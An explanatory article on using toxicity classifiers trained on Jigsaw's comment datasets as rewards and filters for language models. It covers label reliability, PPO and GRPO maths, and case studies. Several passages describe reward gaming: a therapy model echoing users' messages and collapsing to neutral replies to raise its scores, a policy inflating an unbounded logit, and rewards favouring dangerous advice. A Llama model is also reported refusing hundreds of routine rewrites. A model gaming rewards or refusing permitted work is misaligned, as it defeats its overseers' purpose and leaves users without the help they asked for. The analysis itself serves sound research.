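# Toxicity Classifiers as Safety Rewards: Reliability, Transfer and the Jigsaw Datasets

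## Toxicity classifiers and the Jigsaw datasets

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. Most of these models were trained on website comments that paid raters had labeled as toxic or acceptable. The best-known datasets of labeled comments come from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, which released them for three public competitions in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Publishers used the classifiers' scores to moderate discussions. Developers of language models have since used them as a ready-made safety signal. They reward a model in training for text that scores low, or they block replies that score high.

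Judging a chatbot's reply is a different job from moderating a comment section. In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that their father died last week and that they cannot sleep. One possible reply is, "That's so fucking hard. I'm so sorry. Tell me about him, if you feel like it." Another is, "I am very sorry for your loss. Doubling your sleeping tablets and taking them with wine is perfectly safe." A classifier trained on web comments may well give the first reply a high toxicity score, even though it is kind. It may also score the second near zero because it contains no rude words, even though following its advice could kill someone. These scores are guesses, but Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the documentation page for an open-source classifier, supports the first one. It warns that a comment containing swearing will probably be classified as toxic whatever the author's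 tone or intent.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score on its own decides nothing. To act on it, a developer picks a threshold, say 0.8, and treats every text that scores higher as toxic. Vasserman, in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides on Jigsaw's work, gives the example of "Shut up. You're an idiot!", with a toxicity score of 0.9 (and separate scores of 0.4 for insult and 0.1 for threat). With the threshold at 0.8, a filter removes that comment. Vasserman also lists a harmless sentence, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a naively trained model scored at 0.82. The filter removes that as well, and the removal is a false positive: an acceptable text that the classifier flags. (Models of this kind had picked up a link between identity words and abuse, a bias that Jigsaw's own researchers went on to measure.)

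A false negative is the opposite error, a harmful text that the classifier passes. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising it to 0.85 would keep the film festival text and still remove the insult, but it would also let through any abusive comments that score between 0.8 and 0.85. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that people often use the scores directly, without a threshold, to sort text or to decide what a moderator should read first.

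Whether a low score is a false negative depends on what the score is used to measure. The reply about sleeping tablets is not rude, so a low toxicity score is correct for what the classifier was trained to detect. It is a false negative only if a developer uses the score to measure safety. A more accurate toxicity classifier would not help, since it would score the reply even lower.

The mix of errors also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in a given setting that are toxic or harmful. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) found that personal attacks made up about 1% of comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but about 17% of the comments that users wrote around the time moderators blocked them for attacking others. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 comments at the 1% rate, it flags 90 attacks and 495 harmless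 comments, so roughly 85% of its flags are wrong. At the 17% rate, the same classifier flags 1,530 attacks and 415 harmless comments, so about 21% of its flags are wrong.

### What Jigsaw means by "toxic"

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition appears in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a page about Perspective API, the scoring service that Jigsaw runs. A comment has to meet both conditions, so on this reading a rude comment that is unlikely to make anyone leave is not toxic, and neither is a polite comment that is likely to.

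The raters used a more detailed scheme with four options, which Unitary reproduces. "Very Toxic" is for extremely hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments that are "very likely to make you leave a discussion" or stop sharing your view. "Toxic" is for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are "somewhat likely" to have that effect. The other options are "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The public definition concerns what would make *someone* leave, but raters using this scheme consider what would make *them* leave, so their ratings at least partly reflect their own tolerance.

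In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical history of Jigsaw's service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) concluded that the public definition of toxicity does not match the annotation scheme, which would be a larger discrepancy. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but they say the scheme lets a rater apply the label for either one alone. The "Toxic" option as Unitary reproduces it still reads as if both were necessary, so the claim rests on their reading of the scheme as a whole. If they are right, the classifiers learned a broader notion of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published.

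The difference between the definitions affects only one of the two replies to the grieving person. The condolence with the swear word is unlikely to make anyone leave, so it should pass under the joined definition, but a rater who finds the word rude could mark it as toxic under the looser rule. The advice about tablets and wine passes under both because it is neither rude nor off-putting.

Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the second condition itself. They cite a study in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and another that found larger and deeper reply threads under toxic conversations on Twitter. If some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty while others stay to fight, the likelihood that a comment will drive people out depends partly on the readers, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess at it.

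### The Wikipedia comments of 2018

Jigsaw released the first of its datasets for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The comments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The copy in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. Each comment has six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. A label is 1 if a majority of the raters applied it and 0 otherwise.

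Jigsaw's *Research* page reports a workforce of 5,000 crowd-workers, people paid to do small online tasks. According to *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, the original release of the toxicity ratings, several raters judged whether each comment was a "toxic or healthy contribution". Unitary says each comment had up to ten raters. Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw with its talk-page ratings, report that 9.6% of comments in a held-out sample of 31,866 were toxic.

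That share is much higher than a reader of Wikipedia would encounter, probably because of how the comments were sampled. *Ex Machina* describes the sampling for a sister dataset on personal attacks, which Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation built. Wulczyn and colleagues first drew 37,611 comments at random from 63 million talk-page comments. Only 0.9% were attacks, too few to train a classifier, so they added 78,126 comments from users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the share in the combined set to 11.7%. The 9.6% in the toxicity data suggests a similar enrichment, but the comparison is loose because toxicity is a broader category than personal attack.

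The same paper gives the fullest account of how the rating worked. At least ten people rated each comment. Raters had to pass a ten-question test before starting, and the platform mixed more test questions into the work. Anyone whose accuracy on those fell below 70% lost access to the task. The researchers had tried several wordings of the main question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

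When ten people rate a comment, their votes can be turned into a label by majority rule or by keeping the fraction who object. If seven object, the majority label is 1 and the fraction is 0.7. If all ten object, both labels are 1. Wulczyn and colleagues trained models both ways and found that fractions gave better classifiers, even for predicting what the majority would decide. They also point out that the choice changes what a score means. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would object to a text, while a model trained on fractions estimates the share of raters who would object. The Jigsaw datasets contain both kinds of label, so the meaning of a score of 0.6 depends on which kind the model was trained on.

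### The news comments of 2019

The second competition, Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification, used a much larger collection of comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in for news sites. When the plug-in shut down in 2017, its owners left the public comments in an open archive. According to the TensorFlow catalogue, they date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites. The training set has 1,804,874 comments, and the validation and test sets have 97,320 each. The data has the same six labels as before plus one for sexually explicit content, and each label's value is now the fraction of raters who applied it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the Jigsaw paper that introduced the data, reports that 8.00% of the comments are toxic.

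When Jigsaw later published the individual votes, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that they came from nearly 9,000 raters. Most comments were rated by three to ten people, and a few by as many as thousands, because of how Jigsaw sampled comments and tried to improve accuracy. A fraction of one third can therefore come from one vote out of three, which is much weaker evidence than the same fraction from a large group.

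A second round of annotation distinguishes this collection. For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which identities the text mentioned, choosing from lists for gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Jigsaw wanted to know whether classifiers rate comments about some groups as more toxic than comments about others. The raw data already show such a difference, since Borkan and colleagues count 28.38% of the comments that mention homosexuality as toxic, more than three times the overall share. One of the options was "psychiatric disability or mental illness", so the data include some text on mental health. However, news readers wrote that text in public comment sections, and it has little in common with what a person in distress writes to a counsellor or what the counsellor writes back.

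The raters saw each comment alone. According to TensorFlow, they were not shown the earlier comment that a reply answered, although the archive records which one it was. This may not matter much for insults thrown at strangers, but it matters more for replies whose meaning depends on what came before. Jigsaw summarises a follow-up study, done with the Athens University of Economics and Business, in which some raters could see the preceding comment. Context made some posts seem more toxic and others less toxic, and a significant subset of the labels could flip without it. Even so, giving classifiers the context did not seem to improve them. The context-aware set in the catalogue has only 9,969 comments, about half a percent of the main collection.

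### The multilingual comments of 2020

The third competition, Jigsaw Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification, reused the English data from the first two contests for training and added Wikipedia talk-page comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French for validation and testing. The TensorFlow replica has 8,000 validation comments and 63,812 test comments. Towards Data Science's *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution*, an entrant's account, adds that three of the six languages had no training data and the other three had very little. Each comment has a single label, toxic or not, decided by majority vote, but the catalogue doesn't give the number of raters.

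It also doesn't give the share of toxic comments. A dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a multilingual toxicity test file of 63,812 rows, of which 14,410 (22.6%) are toxic. The matching size makes it very likely that this is Jigsaw's test set. If it is, toxic comments are more than twice as common there as in either English collection, and a threshold tuned on the English comments would produce a different mix of errors.

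### How far the labels hold up

With an alpha of 0.45, other people might not label the comments the same way. In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students in data science, mostly from Eastern Europe, relabel 1,983 comments from the 2018 competition. The study's definition was narrower than Jigsaw's, since a comment had to be an insult or an incitement to hate or violence. The new labels still broadly agreed with Jigsaw's, which supports Jigsaw's labels, especially because the researchers deliberately left out the most severe comments. The alpha among the students was 0.57.

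The researchers then read 60 comments on which the students had split three to two. In 41 of them, whether the remark was an insult was a matter of opinion. Twelve were hostile to something other than a person, such as somebody's edits. In five the offensive words were part of a quotation, and in three the writers were abusive about themselves. These last two groups are small here and hardly matter on Wikipedia, but they are common in conversations about distress, where people repeat what an abusive partner called them or call themselves worthless. The Jigsaw labels are least reliable on the kind of text that is common in such conversations.

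Toxicity labels also depend on who does the rating. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Jigsaw researchers gave the same comments to three pools of American raters: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and people who identify as neither. Rater identity had a statistically significant effect on the labels for comments related to those identities, so a different group of raters would have produced a somewhat different dataset.

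### The classifiers

Perspective API is Jigsaw's own classifier, a free online service that has been running since 2017. A program sends it text and gets back a toxicity score, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues report that it covers 18 languages, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and was built into the comment systems of publishers including the *New York Times*. Their survey found 241 research papers that use or study it. They also report that it was trained on 38 million records, so the three competition datasets are only the public part of Jigsaw's data, and outsiders cannot inspect the rest.

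Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a set in which half the texts are toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that 80% of such texts in real traffic are toxic. They also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. Many chatbot replies are longer than that, and the text past the limit has no effect on their score.

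Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Every reward or filter that calls the service will therefore need a replacement.

The most used open alternative is Detoxify, a small software library that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary published in 2020. Anyone can download its models and run them without asking a provider. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* describes three models, one per competition. Unitary took general-purpose language models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on Jigsaw's labels. "Original" uses BERT, an early Google language model, and was trained on the 2018 Wikipedia comments. "Unbiased" uses RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and was trained on the 2019 news comments. "Multilingual"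 uses XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa for many languages, and works in English and the six competition languages. Its last round of training used machine-translated copies of the 2018 comments.

The Detoxify model names don't reflect every change to the models. In January 2021 Unitary added smaller and faster versions of the first two models. In September of that year it replaced the "unbiased" model with one trained on the 2018 and 2019 collections together, so the current version is a RoBERTa trained on merged Jigsaw sets, where some labels began as majority votes and others as fractions. Unitary also cautions that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the library. A paper that reports "Detoxify scores" without naming the model, version and source omits details that could change its numbers.

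Every version of Detoxify is built on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Unitary recommends it for research, for further training on carefully constructed data and for helping human moderators find harmful content faster, but doesn't list certifying a chatbot's replies as safe among the recommended uses.

Some "toxicity" models don't derive from Jigsaw's labels. The Hugging Face page with the multilingual test file offers a training set of 2,880,667 comments, tweets and messages in 55 languages, 416,529 of them toxic. A model trained on it would also return a "toxicity" score, but that score may not be interchangeable with Perspective's. Other tools have dropped the single notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text against a written safety policy, which the developer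 supplies along with the text. Such a policy can forbid dangerous medical advice and permit swearing, so a guard model could in principle judge the two replies to the grieving person correctly. However, Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harm.

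## How a toxicity score becomes a reward or a filter

A filter keeps or discards existing text based on its toxicity score. When developers use the score as a reward instead, training makes the language model less likely to produce text that scores high for toxicity. They no longer need the classifier once training ends, but the model's weights still reflect both its correct and its mistaken scores.

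### Training a language model on a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities by repeating a short loop:

1. The model in training (the policy) writes one or more replies to a prompt.
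2. A classifier scores each reply. If the toxicity score is 0.9, the reward might be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
3. A penalty lowers the reward if the policy has drifted far from the model it started as.
4. The training program adjusts the policy's weights, so that replies with a better reward than expected become more probable and the others less probable.

The policy receives only a score for each reply it generates, never an example of a good reply. Training can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

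Written as a formula, the loop tries to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's reply, r is the reward, E is the average over prompts and replies, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's replies, and it is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability.

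β controls the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser set it to 0.2 for a chatbot that earned +1 for a non-toxic reply and −1 for a toxic one. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start then incurs a penalty of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. This is roughly a quarter of the gap between the two rewards, so the policy can still gain a lot by changing.

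Training moves the model towards the ideal policy, the one that maximises the formula. In that policy, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). In the example of the grieving person, suppose the condolence with the swear word has a toxicity of 0.90 and the advice about sleeping tablets and wine has 0.01. If the reward is 1 minus toxicity and β is 0.2, the odds shift towards the dangerous advice by a factor of exp(0.89/0.2), or about 86. If the starting model wrote the kind reply 1,000 times for every dangerous one, the ideal policy would write it about 12 times. The drift penalty limits this shift only by keeping the policy close to the starting model, and it contains no information about which replies are dangerous.

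### PPO and GRPO

For years, the usual method for adjusting the model's weights was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, but it clips each change. *Help Me Heal*, by Mishra, Priya and Ekbal, uses a clipping range of 0.2 for a counselling chatbot. With that range, if a token starts a round at a probability of 0.10, raising it beyond 0.12 in that round adds nothing further to the objective PPO maximizes.

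Clipping limits how far the policy can move from the previous round's policy, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model. Many small steps can add up to a large change, so clipping alone doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless used clipping without a KL penalty.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic, which saves the memory and computing time that a second network needs. The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, often four. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it depends on which other replies were sampled.

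Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, argue that GRPO suits imperfect reward models for this reason. If a classifier scores every reply to a prompt 0.1 too high, the error cancels out, and training still moves in a useful direction as long as the classifier ranks the replies correctly. The argument is sound for errors shared by all the replies, but it doesn't apply to the two replies to the grieving person, because the classifier ranks them in the wrong order.

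### An illustration: four harmless replies

Dividing by the standard deviation causes its own problem when all the replies are harmless, because it magnifies tiny differences in score. Suppose that four polite replies to one prompt have toxicity scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.005, and that the reward is 1 minus toxicity with no other term. No reader could notice a difference in toxicity this small. The average reward is 0.998, so three replies are 0.001 above it and one is 0.003 below. The standard deviation is about 0.00173, so the advantages are about +0.58 for the first three replies and −1.73 for the fourth.

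Four replies with toxicities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 would get the same advantages as the four polite replies. The reply that scored 0.5 may contain an insult, while the fourth polite reply may have scored 0.005 only because it mentioned a death. GRPO penalizes both equally. In a support service, almost every group of replies would resemble the polite one, so much of the training would follow meaningless score differences.

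Developers can avoid this problem in several ways. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can bias training according to how hard a question is, and gives a setting that turns it off. The polite group's advantages then shrink to +0.001 and −0.003, though the size of every update now depends on the raw scale of the reward. Adding a second reward term also helps. If an empathy score varies by 0.1 or more within the group, it outweighs a toxicity gap of 0.004. Another option is a reward with only two values. When all four replies pass the threshold, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

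### The Hugging Face recipe

The same library, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), comes with a public recipe for training models to be less toxic. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* applies the method to three models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. All three continue a given piece of text and are not chatbots.

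The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings with toxicity scores from Perspective API. The recipe keeps only openings that score above 0.3, because a toxic opening is more likely to produce a toxic continuation, which gives the model more toxic text to learn from. One example in the documentation, about a Bronx police officer accused of lying in court, scores 0.17 and is excluded. The remaining openings are trimmed to between 10 and 15 tokens, and the policy adds about 30 more, a sentence or two. Longer openings produced more toxic text but didn't change how well training converged.

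The selection matters because the models seldom wrote anything toxic, so the reward would otherwise have had little to correct. On a subset of the prompts, four small models that Hugging Face considered had average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020, counting only the text they added.

The reward comes from a RoBERTa classifier that Facebook released. Its training data comes from the Dynabench hate-speech project, not Jigsaw. Annotators in that project wrote new examples over several rounds to fool the current version of the model. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* gives the classifier's definition of hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as religion or gender. This is much narrower than Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, but in practice the classifier also gives high scores to ordinary insults, such as 0.86 for "he is a douchebag".

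The recipe uses the classifier's raw "neutral" logit as the reward instead of that score. Logits are unbounded numbers that the classifier computes for each text, one for "neutral" and one for "toxic", and then converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Hugging Face also tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score as rewards, but found that training ran most smoothly with the raw logit.

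A likely reason is that probabilities flatten out near 1. If the "neutral" logit exceeds the "toxic" one by 4 for one text and by 8 for another, the probabilities of "neutral" are 0.982 and 0.9997. The second text's reward is then 0.018 higher if the reward is the probability, but it can be 4 higher if the reward is the "neutral" logit. The drawback is that the logit has no upper limit, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by making harmless text look even more neutral. It can also increase its reward with text that raises both logits equally, which leaves the toxicity score unchanged.

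For the test, Hugging Face took toxic comments from wiki_toxic, a repackaged version of Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia data, and had each model continue them. It reports the average toxicity of 400 continuations per model:

| Model | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% |

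The scores vary widely between continuations, with standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.32, so even with 400 samples a small drop could be due to chance. If the samples before and after training are independent, the drop for GPT-Neo 2.7B is about five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-J, the largest model, is 0.019, slightly smaller than its standard error of about 0.021, so that model may not have improved. Hugging Face also calls the gap for GPT-J less clear, and suggests larger batches and fewer frozen layers. It found the largest models hard to train because they collapsed when the learning rate was too high.

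### Which classifier graded the result

If the same classifier provides the reward and scores the result, a lower score may only mean that the policy has learned that classifier's quirks. According to the recipe, the scores come from the toxicity metric in Evaluate, another Hugging Face library. By default, that metric uses the same Dynabench classifier that provided the reward, so the evaluation was not independent if the recipe kept the default.

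The published code suggests that the evaluation used a different classifier, which alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes as a detector of offensive text in Danish. The recipe links to its author's personal copy of the metric, and the same author's evaluation script, *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023), loads the Danish model. The copy of the metric on Hugging Face fits this choice, because by default it looks for the Danish model's label, "offensive". In an example in the same file, the model gives similarly low scores to two English sentences, 0.0203 for "he is a douchebag" and 0.0176 for "she went to the library".

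Neither the recipe nor the script specifies which version produced the published table, but the surviving code suggests it was the Danish model. The results are weak evidence either way, because the test is circular with the Dynabench classifier, and the Danish model's scores may have little to do with English toxicity. The recipe demonstrates well how to set up the training, but it doesn't establish that a reader would find the trained models less toxic. It also doesn't test Jigsaw-trained rewards, since Jigsaw's work was used only to help select the prompts and supply the test comments.

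### Filters

Developers can also use toxicity scores without reinforcement learning, by scoring every document in the training collection before training and removing those above a threshold so that the model never learns from them. Villate-Castillo and colleagues warn that removing toxic comments can leave a chatbot short of examples and make its responses unrealistic. Removing abusive messages also deprives the model of examples of good replies to them. Because the classifier scores words with little regard for their purpose, such a filter probably also removes some victims' accounts of abuse.

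Filters are also commonly applied to the model's replies. The program draws a reply, scores it, and shows it to the user if the score is below the threshold, or draws another if it isn't. Villate-Castillo and colleagues' chatbot wrote toxic replies to about 24% of their test prompts before reinforcement learning. If each draw had an independent 24% chance of being toxic, the program would need 1.3 draws on average, and four draws in a row would be toxic for only one prompt in 300. Real failures cluster on difficult prompts, so the true share would be higher, and the developer needs a fallback for those prompts, such as a fixed message.

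Some programs draw a set number of replies and keep the one with the lowest score, which brings back the problem of the four harmless replies. A threshold filter would accept replies scoring 0.001 and 0.005 alike, but choosing the minimum always selects the one at 0.001, so it favours bland replies even when all of them are harmless.

Filters can also act before a reply is finished. Villate-Castillo and colleagues list methods that use a classifier to steer the choice of each token, which they say can make replies incoherent. They also list CRITIC, which sends a draft to Perspective API and prompts the model to correct it.

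A developer can quickly change a filter's threshold or switch the filter off, but undoing a reward's effect requires retraining the model or returning to an earlier version. However, a filter needs its classifier for as long as the product runs, while a model already trained on Perspective's scores will behave the same after the service closes.

### An illustration: warmth against a low score

If a reward consists only of a low toxicity score, a model can do well by answering "OK." to everything. Developers therefore add other terms to the reward. The total then depends on how the terms are weighted, and a modest weight can change which of two replies scores higher.

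Suppose the reward is empathy + w × (1 − toxicity), with both scores between 0 and 1. A warm reply with a swear word in it scores 0.80 for empathy and 0.90 for toxicity, while a bland reply scores 0.55 and 0.01. The warm reply's reward is 0.80 + 0.10w and the bland reply's is 0.55 + 0.99w, so the bland reply gets the higher reward once w exceeds about 0.28. At w = 0.5, for example, it gets about 1.05 and the warm reply gets 0.85.

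With equal weights (w = 1), the warm reply would need an empathy score more than 0.89 higher to win, which is nearly the whole scale. Among replies without swearing, the same weight hardly matters because the toxicity scores barely differ. A developer who checks the weights on ordinary replies may therefore see nothing wrong, since the toxicity term dominates the reward only when a reply contains a word that the classifier scores as toxic.

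Adding empathy doesn't solve the opposite problem either. If the advice about tablets and wine opens with a condolence and scores 0.55 for empathy, it gets the same reward as the bland reply.

### Low toxicity with the meaning kept

A composite reward, which combines the toxicity score with a second term, works best when the second term checks something definite. In text detoxification, a model rewrites a rude comment politely without changing its meaning, so the reward can compare the rewrite with the original. In one example, a sentence with a swear word becomes "What kind of world is this guy really living in".

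Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, defined the reward for a rewritten comment as λ × NonToxic(output) + Sim(input, output). NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, Sim measures how close its meaning is to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. They first trained the model with supervised learning on a filtered fifth of about 11,000 pairs of toxic comments and human rewrites. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling four rewrites per comment and applying a KL penalty for diverging from the first-stage model. This second stage used the toxic comments without their human rewrites.

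The reward classifier was trained on the paper's own training set, and a separate RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw data graded the outputs. The grader classified 96.0% of the outputs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as non-toxic, compared with 95.5% of the human rewrites. The model's outputs scored 82.4 out of 100 for similarity to the original, compared with 77.3 for the human rewrites.

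An older system, DetoxLLM, shows why the second term matters. It reached 95.4% on toxicity, almost the same as the new model, but only 59.2 on similarity. The toxicity score alone would not have shown that DetoxLLM was discarding much of what people had written.

The starting model also mattered. The original Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test comments, and only 58.3% of all its outputs passed the grader. GRPO without the supervised stage raised the pass rate to 78.1%, but the model still refused 99 comments. The trained Llama did worse on unfamiliar text, with 71% of its outputs passing on comments from the DetoxLLM dataset. Yu and colleagues say that their method handles implicit toxicity poorly. All their grades come from automatic models, so the comparison with human writers doesn't measure what readers preferred.

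The paper's novelty is its use of GRPO. It describes itself as the first to apply reinforcement learning to this task, but Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy had already used PPO for it in a 2024 competition entry. Both systems can use a similarity term to check that the output preserves the meaning of the original text, which isn't possible for a support chatbot because its reply to someone in distress has no original.

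### Several toxicity classifiers at once

Villate-Castillo and colleagues combined three toxicity detectors. They used Perspective API for explicit abuse and ToxiGen HateBERT, a Microsoft classifier, for implicit hostility, meaning prejudice without slurs or swearing. They built the third, ToxDialogDefender, which classifies a reply using the conversation before it. It can in principle catch a plain "I agree" that answers a hateful statement, and it was right 86.9% of the time on test conversations.

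The first two covered each other's gaps. Perspective was right on 91% of a balanced sample of Jigsaw comments but on only 62% of ToxiGen's implicit statements. HateBERT managed 82% and 87%. A logistic regression merged them into one verdict:

log(P / (1 − P)) = −0.99 + 5.46 × Perspective + 1.09 × HateBERT(toxic) − 2.08 × HateBERT(non-toxic)

P is the probability that the reply is toxic. If the verdict was toxic, the reward was −1. Otherwise, ToxDialogDefender classified the reply in context and assigned a reward of −1 or +1.

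Because the context-aware model comes last, it can mark a reply as toxic after the other two models have passed it, but it can't reverse a toxic verdict from them. If HateBERT's outputs are probabilities, the formula's weights produce a toxic verdict whenever Perspective's score is above about 0.56, even when HateBERT gives the reply a 100% probability of being non-toxic. A condolence with a swear word could therefore receive −1 without being checked by the context-aware model, the only component that takes the conversation as input. Putting that model first, or letting its verdict override the others, would avoid this.

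The chatbot was BlenderBot 1, a small Facebook model with 90 million parameters. To find prompts that led to toxic replies, the researchers gave it 1.5 million comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, and about 14% did. They then trained it with PPO on part of this data in three set-ups. The share of toxic replies on the test prompts fell from 23.9% to 10.9%, 5.9% and 4.9%, depending on the set-up. The best result came from sampling tokens according to their probabilities during training instead of always taking the most probable one.

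Automatic scores for coherence and grammar held steady or rose slightly, but with longer training the chatbot began to repeat a stock reply saying it didn't understand. The toxicity figures appear to come from the same three-part system that gave the reward, so they have the same weakness as the Hugging Face test on its first reading. The prompts were also online text very unlike a counselling session.

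Li and colleagues divide the reward into politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, rather than types of toxicity. Their reward model, trained on human ratings, scores the prompt and reply together on each of the four qualities. They used GRPO to train three language models on prompts designed to provoke bad answers. For the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and politeness from 0.48 to 0.59, although these scores came from the same reward model used in training. They left out the KL penalty and checked by eye that the style hadn't changed much.

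Scoring safety separately from politeness makes the reward better at distinguishing dangerous advice from a condolence that contains swearing. Averaging the four scores loses part of that benefit. A reply that scores 0.9 for politeness, meaningfulness and actionability but 0.1 for safety averages 0.70, the same as a reply that scores 0.70 on everything. Clear, courteous instructions for something dangerous could get the first set of scores. A developer can avoid this by giving safety more weight, which Li and colleagues had planned to do if their model failed a final check, or by giving no reward to replies below a minimum safety score.

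### Rewards in counselling systems

Two published counselling systems use rewards that do not include a toxicity score. Mishra and colleagues built theirs for victims of crimes such as domestic violence and stalking. Six employees, guided by mental health and legal experts, played victim and counsellor to produce 1,006 conversations. The reward has five terms: 0.3 for the right counselling strategy, 0.2 each for politeness, empathy and fit with the conversation, and 0.1 for not repeating the previous reply.

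Politeness is the closest reward here to toxicity, but its classifier was trained on counsellors' replies labelled impolite, neutral or polite, the same kind of text it later scored. A Jigsaw-trained classifier would have applied a standard learned from Wikipedia and news comments. In conversations with human evaluators, adding the rewards raised the system's average politeness rating from 3.96 to 4.41 out of 5 and its empathy rating from 2.28 to 2.85. The starting values suggest that the system was already fairly polite but not very empathetic, so a toxicity reward would have addressed the smaller problem.

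Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, also used five terms, with weights of 1.1 for text quality, 1.2 for matching the therapist's labelled emotion, 1.1 for relevance, and 0.7 each for empathy and positive sentiment. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on dialogue from the television series *In Treatment*, and intended it to suggest wording to therapists, not to talk to patients directly. The sentiment score came from a general-purpose classifier trained on film reviews, which may not transfer well to therapy dialogue, just as a toxicity classifier trained on web comments may not.

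Their results show how a policy can satisfy a reward without serving its purpose. The model matched the labelled emotion 99.3% of the time, but most of the therapists' lines were labelled "neutral", and the researchers acknowledge that it had overfitted to neutral replies. The relevance term measured similarity to the user's message, which a model can easily increase by repeating the message. To someone who didn't know how to answer an ex-partner's texts, the model sometimes replied, "So you're not sure how to respond?" A low toxicity score would not have revealed these problems, but GPT-4o-mini, judging on six written criteria, gave the trained model an average of 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 5.

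### Where these classifiers are used now

In 2026, Hugging Face's *Examples*, the index for version 1.12 of its library, lists neither the detoxification recipe nor any other toxicity task. It marks PPO as experimental, and most of its reinforcement learning examples use GRPO for mathematics, games and tool use, where a program can often check whether the answer is right. The index is only a rough guide to practice, but it suggests that a toxicity classifier is no longer a standard first reward for newcomers.

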